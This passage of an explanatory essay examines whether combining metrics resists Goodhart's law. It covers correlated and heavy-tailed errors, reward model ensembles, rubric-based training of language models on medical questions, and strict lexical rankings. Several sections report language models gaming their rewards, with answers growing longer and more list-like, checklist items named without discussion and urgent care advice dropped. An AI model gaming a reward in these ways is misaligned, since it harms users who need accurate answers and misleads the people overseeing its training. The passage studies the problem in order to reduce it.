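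Noise also matters if people dislike uncertain pay. Thiele (2009), in *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies*, finds that removing the distortion is optimal only if the weights that do so also make the evaluation as precise as possible. Suppose the reading score is noisy, the arithmetic score with absentees counted as zero is exact, and the school's dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the noise equals 1. Thiele's formula then gives optimal bonuses of 0.6 for reading and 0.8 for arithmetic, instead of 1 for each. The designer accepts too little effort on reading and some wasted effort on attendance to make the school's pay less uncertain.

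Something important may also have no metric. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an owner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes a house on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous. They assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, that the job is worthless without some care, and that attention to one aspect takes attention from the other. Under these assumptions, the best bonus for finishing on time is zero. Adding more metrics of punctuality would not change this, and a bonus based on their sum would be worse than a fixed fee.

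### Averaging random errors

Tricks raise a metric systematically, but metrics also contain random errors, the source of regressional Goodhart. Averaging helps less against these if the errors are correlated. If n metrics have errors with the same variance s², and the correlation between any two errors is r, then the error in their average has variance

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives this by adding the variances of the n errors and the covariances of all the pairs, then dividing by n². The term containing n shrinks as the designer adds metrics. The remaining term, s²r, comes from error the metrics share and stays the same however many there are.

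In the earlier bell-curve example, 50% of a high score was real with one metric and 67% with two independent ones. If the true value and each error have a variance of 1, the real share is 1 / (1 + the variance of the average error). Ten independent metrics raise it to 91%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten metrics raise it to only 65%, and adding more can't raise it above the 67% that two independent metrics give.

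This can be expressed as an effective number of metrics, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, have rather small effective numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new set of instructions. The panel was still better than any single judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that adding judges beyond five brought negligible benefit, and that the effective number levelled off between 2.3 and 3.1, depending on the data.

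The scores alone are not enough to work out how much error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. Suppose every answer in a certain style were one point worse than we thought, and every judge overrated that style by one point more than we thought. The scores would be the same. Judges who agree may all be right or all be making the same mistake, and telling these apart requires outside evidence of quality, such as a checked solution. If that evidence is noisy, its errors look like errors that all the judges share, so Afrin and Shihab recommend using two independent sources.

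They also calculate how much a search can exploit the errors. If an optimiser picks the best-scoring of K candidates, and the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant bias, where v is roughly the variance of the average error. This limit grows slowly with K, only doubling when the number of candidates rises from ten to ten thousand. Averaging four independent judges instead of using one halves the limit, but averaging doesn't help if the judges share all their errors.

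### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculations so far assume that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of wealth or earthquake size, extreme values are uncommon but still frequent enough to matter. If errors are distributed this way, a very high score is more likely to come from a very large error than from a very good option.

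El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a metric equal to the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between metric and goal among the top-scoring options falls extremely slowly towards zero as selection becomes stricter. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal and follows a *power law*, in which the chance of an error above x falls only as a power of x, the correlation can become negative, and further selection then makes the results worse. They estimate that a metric with an overall correlation of 0.9 may be harmful when used to select less than the top 49% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

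Averaging helps less here. Suppose each of ten metrics has an independent error whose chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³. A single extreme error must be ten times as large to move the average as far as it would move one metric. An error that large is a thousand times rarer, but it can occur in any of the ten metrics, so extreme errors in the average are about a hundred times rarer than in one metric. This is a large improvement, but the tail keeps the same shape, so a strong enough optimiser will still reach the point where errors dominate. If the chance is proportional to 1/x instead, the larger error is only ten times rarer, and the ten metrics in which it can occur cancel the gain from averaging.

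*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses the case where the errors depend on the true goal. If goal and error follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the expected true value keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation between the two disappears among the top options. They call this "benign". If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected share of a high score that reflects true value is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). For a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 67% if goal and error are unrelated and 60% if c is 0.5. If c is −0.5, so that good options tend to be underrated, it is 100%.

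The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where the largest errors tend to occur on the worst options. As the score rises, the expected true value falls towards its minimum. In one version, doubling the score that an option must reach cuts its expected true value to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the decline faster, the reverse of what one would expect if the errors were independent.

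Majka and El-Mhamdi leave combining several metrics to future work, but suggest that it might help through "natural variance reduction". The example of the ten metrics shows why this may not be enough. Combining metrics can shrink ordinary errors while leaving the rare, enormous ones that a strong optimiser looks for.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. If training raises the score too far, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models. If it averages them, the result is a weighted sum with equal weights, so experiments with these ensembles test whether a weighted sum is harder to game than one metric.

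*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first such study of language models. The researchers used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained five much smaller ones to imitate it. The five had the same data and starting point and differed only in their random seeds. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training data to simulate human disagreement.

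With the mislabelled data, however, the plain average still led to overoptimisation. Using the lowest of the five scores did not, and neither did subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed. When the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, these more cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

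Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using preferences from real people. They *pretrained* five language models from scratch on general text, then used the preferences to train each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Similar accuracy on ordinary data therefore did not mean that the models made the same errors in the cases an optimiser finds.

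Ensembles of reward models were harder to game when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in later training. In a test on summarising online posts, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared it with the original model's summary. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the scoring, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not.

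Some ways of gaming the reward worked against every ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, and people had liked them no more than other answers. Summaries doubled in length when they were optimised for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when they were optimised for factual accuracy, since including fewer details reduces the chance of error. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues think that optimisation moves the answers so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

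In more recent tests, averaging also helped but left most of the problem in place. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and used five judges to select one. The model solved only 3% of the problems on an average attempt, so the numbers may be different for stronger models. Averaged over all possible panels, using five judges instead of one raised the proportion of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. But selecting by the average of all five judges gave a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, while at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of them.

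## Does it matter how the metrics are combined, if the result is still one number?

How a designer combines the metrics matters, even though the result is always one number. Two composite scores built from the same metrics can select different options from the same set, because they differ in how much a high result on one metric can make up for a low result on another. A better rule for combining metrics reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment with medical questions, changing only this rule undid about a third of the damage from a weighted sum.

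### Four rules on the same menu

No weighted sum selects balanced work on the menu where it scores only 5 on each metric. The table compares the plain sum with three other composite scores. The last is 1 if both metrics are at least 4, and 0 otherwise.

| Option | Metrics | Sum | Product | Minimum | Both at least 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced work | (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
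| Push on metric 1 | (10, 2) | 12 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Push on metric 2 | (2, 10) | 12 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The sum selects a push, while the other three rules select balanced work, which is best for the pupils.

The designer can still get these rules wrong. A product can also be weighted, by raising each metric to a power, and balanced work then wins only if metric 1 has between 43% and 57% of the weight. The minimum has no weights, but it depends on the units. If the arithmetic test had five times as many marks, the options would score (5, 25), (10, 10) and (2, 50), and the push on metric 1 would have the highest minimum. Changing the units doesn't affect which option has the highest product, but moving the zero point can. If each test gave ten free marks, balanced work would have a product of 225 and each push would have 240.

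The example also favours the minimum, because the true value of every option in the table equals its lower metric. If pupils benefited from reading and arithmetic separately, so that the true value was the total, the pushes would be worth 12 and balanced work 10. Of the four rules, only the sum would then be right. No rule is best for every true goal, so the designer has to know something about how the parts of the goal combine to determine the true value.

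### Compensation and the cheapest metric

The rules differ in how far a gain on one metric can offset a loss on the other. With an equally weighted sum, a one-point gain always offsets a one-point loss. With a product, the rate depends on the current scores. At (5, 5) the rate is one for one, but at (10, 2) offsetting a small loss on metric 2 takes a gain five times as large on metric 1. With the minimum, no gain on the higher metric offsets any loss on the lower one.

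The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) compares two imaginary countries that each have four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Adding the scores gives both countries the same total, although life in them would be very different. The geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of the product, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. It also gives a country more reason to improve its low scores. Raising a 1 to a 2 increases the first country's mean by 19%, while raising a 6 to a 7 increases the second's by only 4%. A geometric mean still lets high scores partly make up for low ones, so the handbook recommends neither method to someone who thinks that economic growth can never make up for environmental damage.

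In 2010, the United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an average that adds life expectancy, education and income to a geometric mean, which multiplies them. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the old average treated the three as perfect substitutes, and the geometric mean was meant to avoid this. One drawback is that if two countries have the same life expectancy, an extra year of life now adds more to the score of the richer and better-educated one.

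Compensation matters for gaming because metrics differ in how hard they are to raise. Suppose that a school starts from zero on both metrics and has 12 hours to spend. One hour adds a point in reading, but a point in arithmetic takes two hours. The best plan depends on the rule:

- For the sum, the school spends all 12 hours on reading and scores (12, 0).
- For the product, it spends six hours on each and scores (6, 3).
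- For the minimum, it spends four hours on reading and eight on arithmetic and scores (4, 4).

The sum gives the same reward for every reading point, however many the school already has, so all the effort goes into the metric that raises the sum most per hour. Changing the weights doesn't balance the effort here. If a point of arithmetic counts for less than two points of reading, the school spends every hour on reading, and if it counts for more, the school spends every hour on arithmetic. Effort was more evenly split in the earlier multi-task model only because each further unit of an activity was harder to produce than the last.

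A metric may be easy to raise because a trick works on it. Multiplying the metrics together doesn't remove the trick, and the school still spends half its time on reading. But the school can no longer use the trick as a complete substitute for teaching arithmetic.

The option with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms, so a defender of the objection could reply that the product is really a sum. But the original objection was about a sum in which a point of reading always offsets the same number of points of arithmetic. In a sum of logarithms, that number changes with the scores, because each extra point adds less to a logarithm than the last one did.

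### Diminishing returns and soft maximin

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that people fear Goodhart's law partly because they know their true goals have diminishing returns. He imagines a robot that can move along a row of three squares. It earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct end square, but it doesn't know which end is correct. If it gives the left square a probability of 50.1%, its best plan is to go left and stay there forever.

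Armstrong thinks this is not a Goodhart failure, though it looks like a typical one because a tiny difference in probability makes the right square irrelevant. Someone who wants the robot on the right square, but doesn't know in advance which square the robot will rate as more likely, would agree to the plan, since a robot that went back and forth would waste turns in the middle.

The answer changes if the returns diminish even slightly. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth only 1/(log n + 1), and that later points count for slightly less than earlier ones. The robot then does best if it keeps returning to both squares, even if it is almost certain which one is correct. Armstrong compares this with human values, under which a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is worse than one with both. Maximising a sum of proxies does more harm when the true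 goal has diminishing returns and the sum leaves them out.

Diminishing returns are only one of Armstrong's conditions for not worrying unduly about Goodhart's law. The system must also consider the true goal among its candidates, without penalizing it for being complicated, and he expects this to be the hardest condition to meet. The candidates also need comparable scales, or the system will put most of its effort into whichever is easiest to raise. One commenter doubted that anybody could infer the right rate of diminishing returns, and warned that a wrong rate could lead to milder versions of the same problem. Rohin Shah noted that the argument assumes the system cannot learn more about the true goal. If it can, committing to its current best guess is almost always worse.

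Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, built diminishing returns into the composite score itself. *Maximin* is another name for the minimum rule. Their "soft" version is a compromise between this and a plain sum. It transforms each metric x before adding the results, and the formula that did best in their tests was:

- ln(x + 1) if x is above zero;
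- 1 − e^(−x) if x is zero or below.

For the school, balanced work at (5, 5) narrowly beats each push, by 3.58 to 3.50. The rule is much stricter about losses. An option that scores −3 on one metric needs nearly 200 million points on the other to match (0, 0). Like the minimum, the rule depends on the units. If all the school's scores were a tenth as large, a push would win by 0.88 to 0.81, because the logarithm is almost a straight line for scores near zero.

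Smith and his co-authors tested the rule in small grid worlds, where an agent had to complete a task without causing side effects. In one, it had to deliver bottles without leaving any dropped ones behind. On three of the four tasks, the agent learned faster than with an existing method based on a safety threshold, and its final performance was equally good. They suggest that such rules may reduce Goodhart effects by avoiding too much pressure on any single metric, but they did not test this.

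### An experiment with medical rubrics

More direct evidence comes from training language models with *rubrics*. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for an answer. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the training reward is usually a weighted sum of its verdicts:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (total of the positive weights)

Here s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer fits the criterion's description and 0 if not. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights, and the reward cannot go below 0 or above 1.

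*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines whether this sum is itself a cause of gaming. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with rubrics of typically 20 to 30 criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers then measured two things on HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations:

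- *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for the particular question. These resemble the criteria used in training.
- *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that played no part in training. They include whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

Coverage is thus close to the composite score that training raised, while appropriateness is an independent check on the true goal. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and a different model graded the answers during training. On a standard measure of agreement with doctors' verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor.

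Training the 4B model on the weighted sum raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking it.

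The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a risky, unnecessary test did not lower it at all. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so only the gain from naming items was clearly larger than the noise. A model could therefore drop the key advice, name one more item and still score higher.

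### What made the difference

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the main results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
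| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Full method (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A lower length limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness. Better weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from duplicate and formatting criteria, and penalised unnecessary tests.

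Two judges from different model families compared pairs of answers without seeing any rubric, and both favored the untrained model over the model trained on the weighted sum. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, one chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of cases and the other in 94%.

A *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving away from its original behaviour, helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Two small penalties left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9 while reducing coverage. The largest penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4 and the answers were almost as short as before training.

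The training data did not cause the problem either. The dataset came with model answers, each the best of six by rubric score. When the researchers trained the 4B model to imitate these answers, without any reward, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, so on these two measures imitation did better than any of the rewards. Part of the reason may be that picking the best of six answers optimizes for the rubric score far less than hundreds of steps of training do. But the imitating model's scores on medical and scientific exam questions fell.

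Changing how the criteria were combined helped. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria but sorted each question's criteria into a few groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score, and coverage rose too. With this reward, naming an extra item in an answer no longer brought any gain.

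### How the full method works

ProRubric extends this grouping by having a language model rewrite each group of criteria as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The model also adds a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the whole group fail whatever else the answer contains.

One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 criteria, whose weights totalled 233. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognising an emergency (59), possible causes (118), tests to expect (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation loses all 59 points for the emergency group, however much detail it gives about whiplash.

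The formula has three steps:

1. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it does not. For a criterion that describes a mistake, complying means avoiding the mistake.
2. The score Sₖ of group k is the product of the q values in it, so a single zero makes the group's score zero. The group's weight Wₖ is the total of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs.
3. The reward is (W₁S₁ + … + W_K S_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K), where the number of groups, K, is between two and five.

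In practice the judge reads each group's description and gives one verdict on it, so nobody multiplies the separate values.

Multiplying scores instead of adding them changes how much an answer gains by meeting one more criterion. Suppose four equally weighted criteria make up half of the total weight. In a sum, meeting one of them always adds 12.5% of the full reward. If the four scores are multiplied as a group, meeting one adds, on average, half the full reward times the chance that the answer meets the other three. If the model meets each of those three independently half the time, the gain is about 6% of the full reward, and if it meets each 90% of the time, the gain is about 36%. The model therefore gains much more from completing a good answer than from adding one easy item to a poor one.

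The failure clauses cover things that no criterion mentions. In the editing experiment, recommending an unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points with the clauses, compared with 1.4 points with grouping alone. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

ProRubric scores 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, both better than the weighted sum, but its appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model gives cautious answers that score well on appropriateness but miss most of the specific criteria, so some of the gap may come from saying more. But the reward still adds up the groups, so a model can still gain by adding material. Answers averaged 9,800 characters after training with ProRubric, up from 3,000 before. In a repeat run, the model trained on the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 on appropriateness within 50 steps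 and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3.

ProRubric's reward is one number, and the model still gamed it, as the objection predicts. But the simple grouping did much less damage than the weighted sum, even though the two used identically worded criteria, the same questions and the same training method. Both rewards were single numbers, so that fact alone can't explain the difference in damage.

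Appropriateness was just as high when the judge read the whole list and gave one mark from 1 to 10, or when ProRubric allowed partial credit for a group, so the experiment doesn't show that "all must hold" is the best rule. Under all of these rewards, no criterion earns points on its own. The choice of criteria also matters, since adding one about staying on topic raised appropriateness to 34.2 even with a weighted sum.

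The results also varied by subject. The researchers tested answers in four fields on general criteria, such as whether the answer left out unhelpful material:

| Field | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Even the weighted sum improved the answers on writing tasks. On science tasks, grouping the original criteria or rewriting them one by one recovered at most about three points, while ProRubric, which groups and rewrites them together, recovered 7.5.

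### Other rules for rubrics

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also move away from the plain sum because it makes all gains "mutually compensatory", so that a gain on one criterion can offset a failure on another. They divide criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and the usual weighted sum otherwise. A model that answers questions about images scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average with their method than with training that checked only the final answer. The method also changed how the judge checked each criterion, so the new rule may account for only some of this gain.

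*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) focuses on criteria that depend on one another. A plain sum can give credit for a later step even if the answer got an earlier, necessary step wrong. The paper's method builds a graph of these dependencies and uses it to adjust each criterion's score before adding. A person or model must identify the dependencies, whereas ProRubric needs only groups.

### The costs of strict rules

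If every metric must be good, one faulty metric can make the whole result fail. Suppose a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that an answer meets. An answer that meets all 30 criteria then loses 5% of an equally weighted sum on average, but it has only a 21% chance of passing a rule that requires all 30. Multiplying the metrics has the same weakness, since a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero.

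With many metrics, a strict rule can also prevent any action at all. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, considers an agent that scores the effects of its actions on dozens of objectives. Nearly everything the agent could do would make at least one objective worse, so strict maximin would usually favor doing nothing. This is one of the paper's reasons for proposing a softer rule.

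Strict rules can also give a system too little to learn from. The training method in the medical experiment compares eight answers to the same question and learns nothing if they all get the same reward. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, all eight rewards were equal for about two thirds of the questions. Appropriateness was about the same as with several groups, at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Using two to five groups is a compromise that lets a high score in one group make up for some of a low score in another, so that more answers get different rewards.

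Another compromise is to limit how much each criterion can contribute. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether composite scores rank answers by the number of criteria they truly meet. With one judge model, adding up yes-or-no verdicts, which produce many ties, ranked only 31% of the sets of answers perfectly. Adding up the judge's degrees of confidence instead raised this to 75%.

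With confidence scores, equal weights no longer give the criteria equal influence, because a criterion the judge is more decisive about moves the total more. Correcting this imbalance directly made the order worse, with 70% of the sets right, partly because it magnified errors on criteria where the judge was unsure. Fan and colleagues got the best results by capping how far any one criterion could separate two answers. The cap stops one extreme score from outweighing many others, without letting a single failure veto the whole answer. But because the correct order in this test is based on a count of criteria, the test can't show whether the cap would protect the most important criterion.

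Designers also sometimes want high scores on some metrics to compensate for low scores on others. ResearchQA, a test made up of research questions, rewards answers that cover as many relevant points as possible. The weighted sum did better there than ProRubric, scoring 62.9 to 61.1 with the 4B model and 65.8 to 64.9 with the 8B model. ProRubric's answers tended to summarise the main methods and leave out some unusual ones that the weighted sum's answers listed.

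## Does ranking the metrics in strict order of priority avoid the problem?

Ranking the metrics in strict order of priority avoids the weighted sum, but it doesn't prevent gaming and can make it worse. When scores vary continuously, no single number, whether a weighted sum or anything else, can reproduce a strict ranking. But the optimiser then puts any gain on the top metric ahead of everything else, and usually games that metric as if it were the only one. A strict ranking works well when the top metric is reliable and many options satisfy it fully.

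### A ranking that no single number can express

A *lexical* (or *lexicographic*) ordering ranks the metrics and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If the school ranks reading above arithmetic, a plan that scores 8 in reading and 0 in arithmetic beats one that scores 7 in reading and 10 in arithmetic.

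In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that it is impossible to give every option a number so that the lexically better option always has the higher one, as Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, recounts. A set of lecture slides by the economist Mark Dean, *Utility Maximization 2*, contains a short proof. Suppose that the reading score can be any real number from 0 to 10, that the arithmetic score is either 1 or 2, and that a suitable function u exists:

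1. For each reading score a, u(a, 2) is higher than u(a, 1), because arithmetic breaks the tie. Each reading score therefore has its own interval on the number line, from u(a, 1) to u(a, 2).
2. If b is a higher reading score than a, then u(b, 1) is higher than u(a, 2). The interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a, so no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, so each reading score can be paired with a different fraction.
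4. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions. So u does not exist.

A weighted sum would be a function of this kind, so it is not literally true that every optimiser of several metrics maximises a weighted sum. An optimiser that follows a lexical ordering is an exception, even if it can mix its options. Vamplew and colleagues give this as one reason why a scalar reward is not enough.

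### Large weights and repeated sums

A defender of the objection can reply that real scores have a limited number of digits. If both tests have whole-number marks from 0 to 10, the sum 11 × reading + arithmetic ranks every pair of options in lexical order, because one extra reading mark adds 11 and a lower arithmetic score subtracts at most 10. In general, the weight on reading must be more than R/g times the weight on arithmetic, where R is the range of arithmetic scores and g is the smallest gap between two reading scores. If the same tests are marked in hundredths, the weight on reading must be more than 1,000 times the weight on arithmetic.

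When the number of options is finite, there is a smallest nonzero gap between their scores on each metric, so some weighted sum always reproduces the strict ranking. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* about giving indivisible objects to people in order of priority. Maximizing one weighted sum of people's welfare gives the same allocation if the weights differ enough.

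The reply can fail on a menu with a curved edge. Suppose the school can reach any point on or below a quarter circle that runs from (10, 5) to (5, 10) and has its centre at (5, 5). A lexical ordering that ranks reading first selects (10, 5). A sum that gives reading 100 times the weight of arithmetic selects about (9.9998, 5.05), because near (10, 5) a small gain in arithmetic barely lowers reading. Larger weights on reading bring the choice closer to (10, 5), but it never gets there. If arithmetic has no weight, (10, 5) ties with every point between it and (10, 0), including (10, 0) itself.

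Two sums in succession solve this. The school first maximises reading alone, then maximises reading plus arithmetic among the options that tied for first place. Che and colleagues prove that this works in general. On a closed, convex menu, an option is undominated if and only if it survives a series of rounds with these properties:

- each round maximises a weighted sum, with no negative weights, among the winners of the previous round;
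- the last round gives every metric a positive weight;
- there are no more rounds than metrics.

This is more exact than the fungibility theorem, under which an undominated option maximises a single weighted sum, but dominated options may tie with it. Part of the objection therefore still holds, because an optimiser with a lexical ordering does maximise weighted sums on a convex menu, though it may have to maximise several in succession.

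Che and colleagues also construct a single score that the chosen option maximises. On the curved menu, this could be the lower of m₁ − 10 and m₁ + m₂ − 15, where m₁ is reading and m₂ is arithmetic. But someone must already know that the answer is (10, 5) to write this score down, so it doesn't help anyone make the choice.

In reinforcement learning, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a single reward that depends only on the current situation and action can rank all policies in the same order as a rule with several objectives, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Except in trivial cases, no weighted sum can reproduce a lexical ordering, so no single reward of this kind can either. A single reward can still make any one deterministic policy the best. But learning systems seldom find the best policy in a complex task, so the reward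 also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### Gaming the top metric

A strict ranking does not protect the school's pupils. If reading ranks first, the school chooses the push on reading (metric 1) from the original menu, as it would if reading were the only metric. That option scores (10, 2) and has a true value of 2. If arithmetic ranks first, the school chooses the push on arithmetic instead. With equal weights, it would have chosen balanced work, which scores (7, 7), so the strict ranking does worse here than a simple sum.

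Ranking reading strictly above arithmetic prevents compensation in only one direction. No arithmetic score can make up for a lower reading score, but the smallest gain in reading makes up for any loss in arithmetic. A plan that scores 7.01 in reading and 0 in arithmetic beats balanced work. If the school can always find a way to raise the reading score slightly, whether by teaching or by a trick, it never has a reason to consider arithmetic.

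The lower-priority metric matters only when plans tie on the higher one, and finer measurement makes ties rarer. Suppose the school has 20 plans, and each plan's reading score is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. Two or more plans then tie for first place about 66% of the time. With 1,000 equally likely scores instead of 11, ties for first place happen about 1% of the time. Random errors in the test also break ties. If two plans are equally good for reading, the luckier one wins, even if the other is much better for arithmetic.

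### Stopping at a threshold

A designer can create more ties by treating all sufficiently good scores as equal. In a *thresholded* lexical ordering, the optimiser pursues the top metric only up to a set level and then turns to the next one. With a threshold of 7 for reading, the school's options count as follows:

| Option | Metrics | Metrics with reading counted up to 7 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
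| Balanced work | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | 7 |
| Push on metric 1 | (10, 2) | (7, 2) | 2 |
| Push on metric 2 | (2, 10) | (2, 10) | 2 |

Balanced work and the push on metric 1 now tie on reading, and balanced work wins on arithmetic. Any threshold above 2 and up to 7 gives the same result. With a higher threshold, the push on metric 1 wins. With a threshold of 2 or less, all three options tie on reading, so the push on metric 2 wins.

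The right threshold depends on what good teaching can achieve. On the harder menu, where balanced work scores only (5, 5), a threshold of 7 selects the push on metric 1, while a threshold of 5 selects balanced work. No weighted sum can select balanced work on that menu.

Skalse and Abate analyse a very similar rule, which ignores the second metric until the first reaches its threshold. A single number can express this rule. It equals the reading score if that is below 7, and otherwise 7 plus the arithmetic score. Balanced work then gets 14 and the pushes get 9 and 2. This composite score is not a weighted sum, so their theorem still rules out a single reward that ranks all policies this way, except in trivial cases.

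A designer who doesn't know what is achievable can set a *tolerance* instead. For example, the school could keep every option whose reading score is within 3 points of the best, then choose the one with the highest arithmetic score. On the original menu, any tolerance of at least 3 but less than 8 also selects balanced work. But a new option can change the result even if nobody chooses it. If the school discovers a trick that scores (13, 0), balanced work is no longer within 3 points of the best reading score, so the school chooses the push on metric 1. With a fixed threshold of 7, it would still choose balanced work.

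Neither method limits the last metric in the ranking. If drilling for the arithmetic test could give the school a score of (7, 12), both methods would rank drilling above balanced work, one of the original options, even if drilling taught the pupils almost nothing.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two families of algorithms that learn to follow a strict ranking of rewards. The first generalises a 1998 algorithm by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári by adding a tolerance. It works as follows:

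1. For each reward, the system estimates the future total that each possible action would bring.
2. It keeps the actions whose estimates for the top reward are within the tolerance of the best.
3. Among these, it keeps the actions within the tolerance of the best on the second reward, and so on down the ranking.
4. It picks at random from the actions that remain, but occasionally tries any action at all so that it keeps learning.

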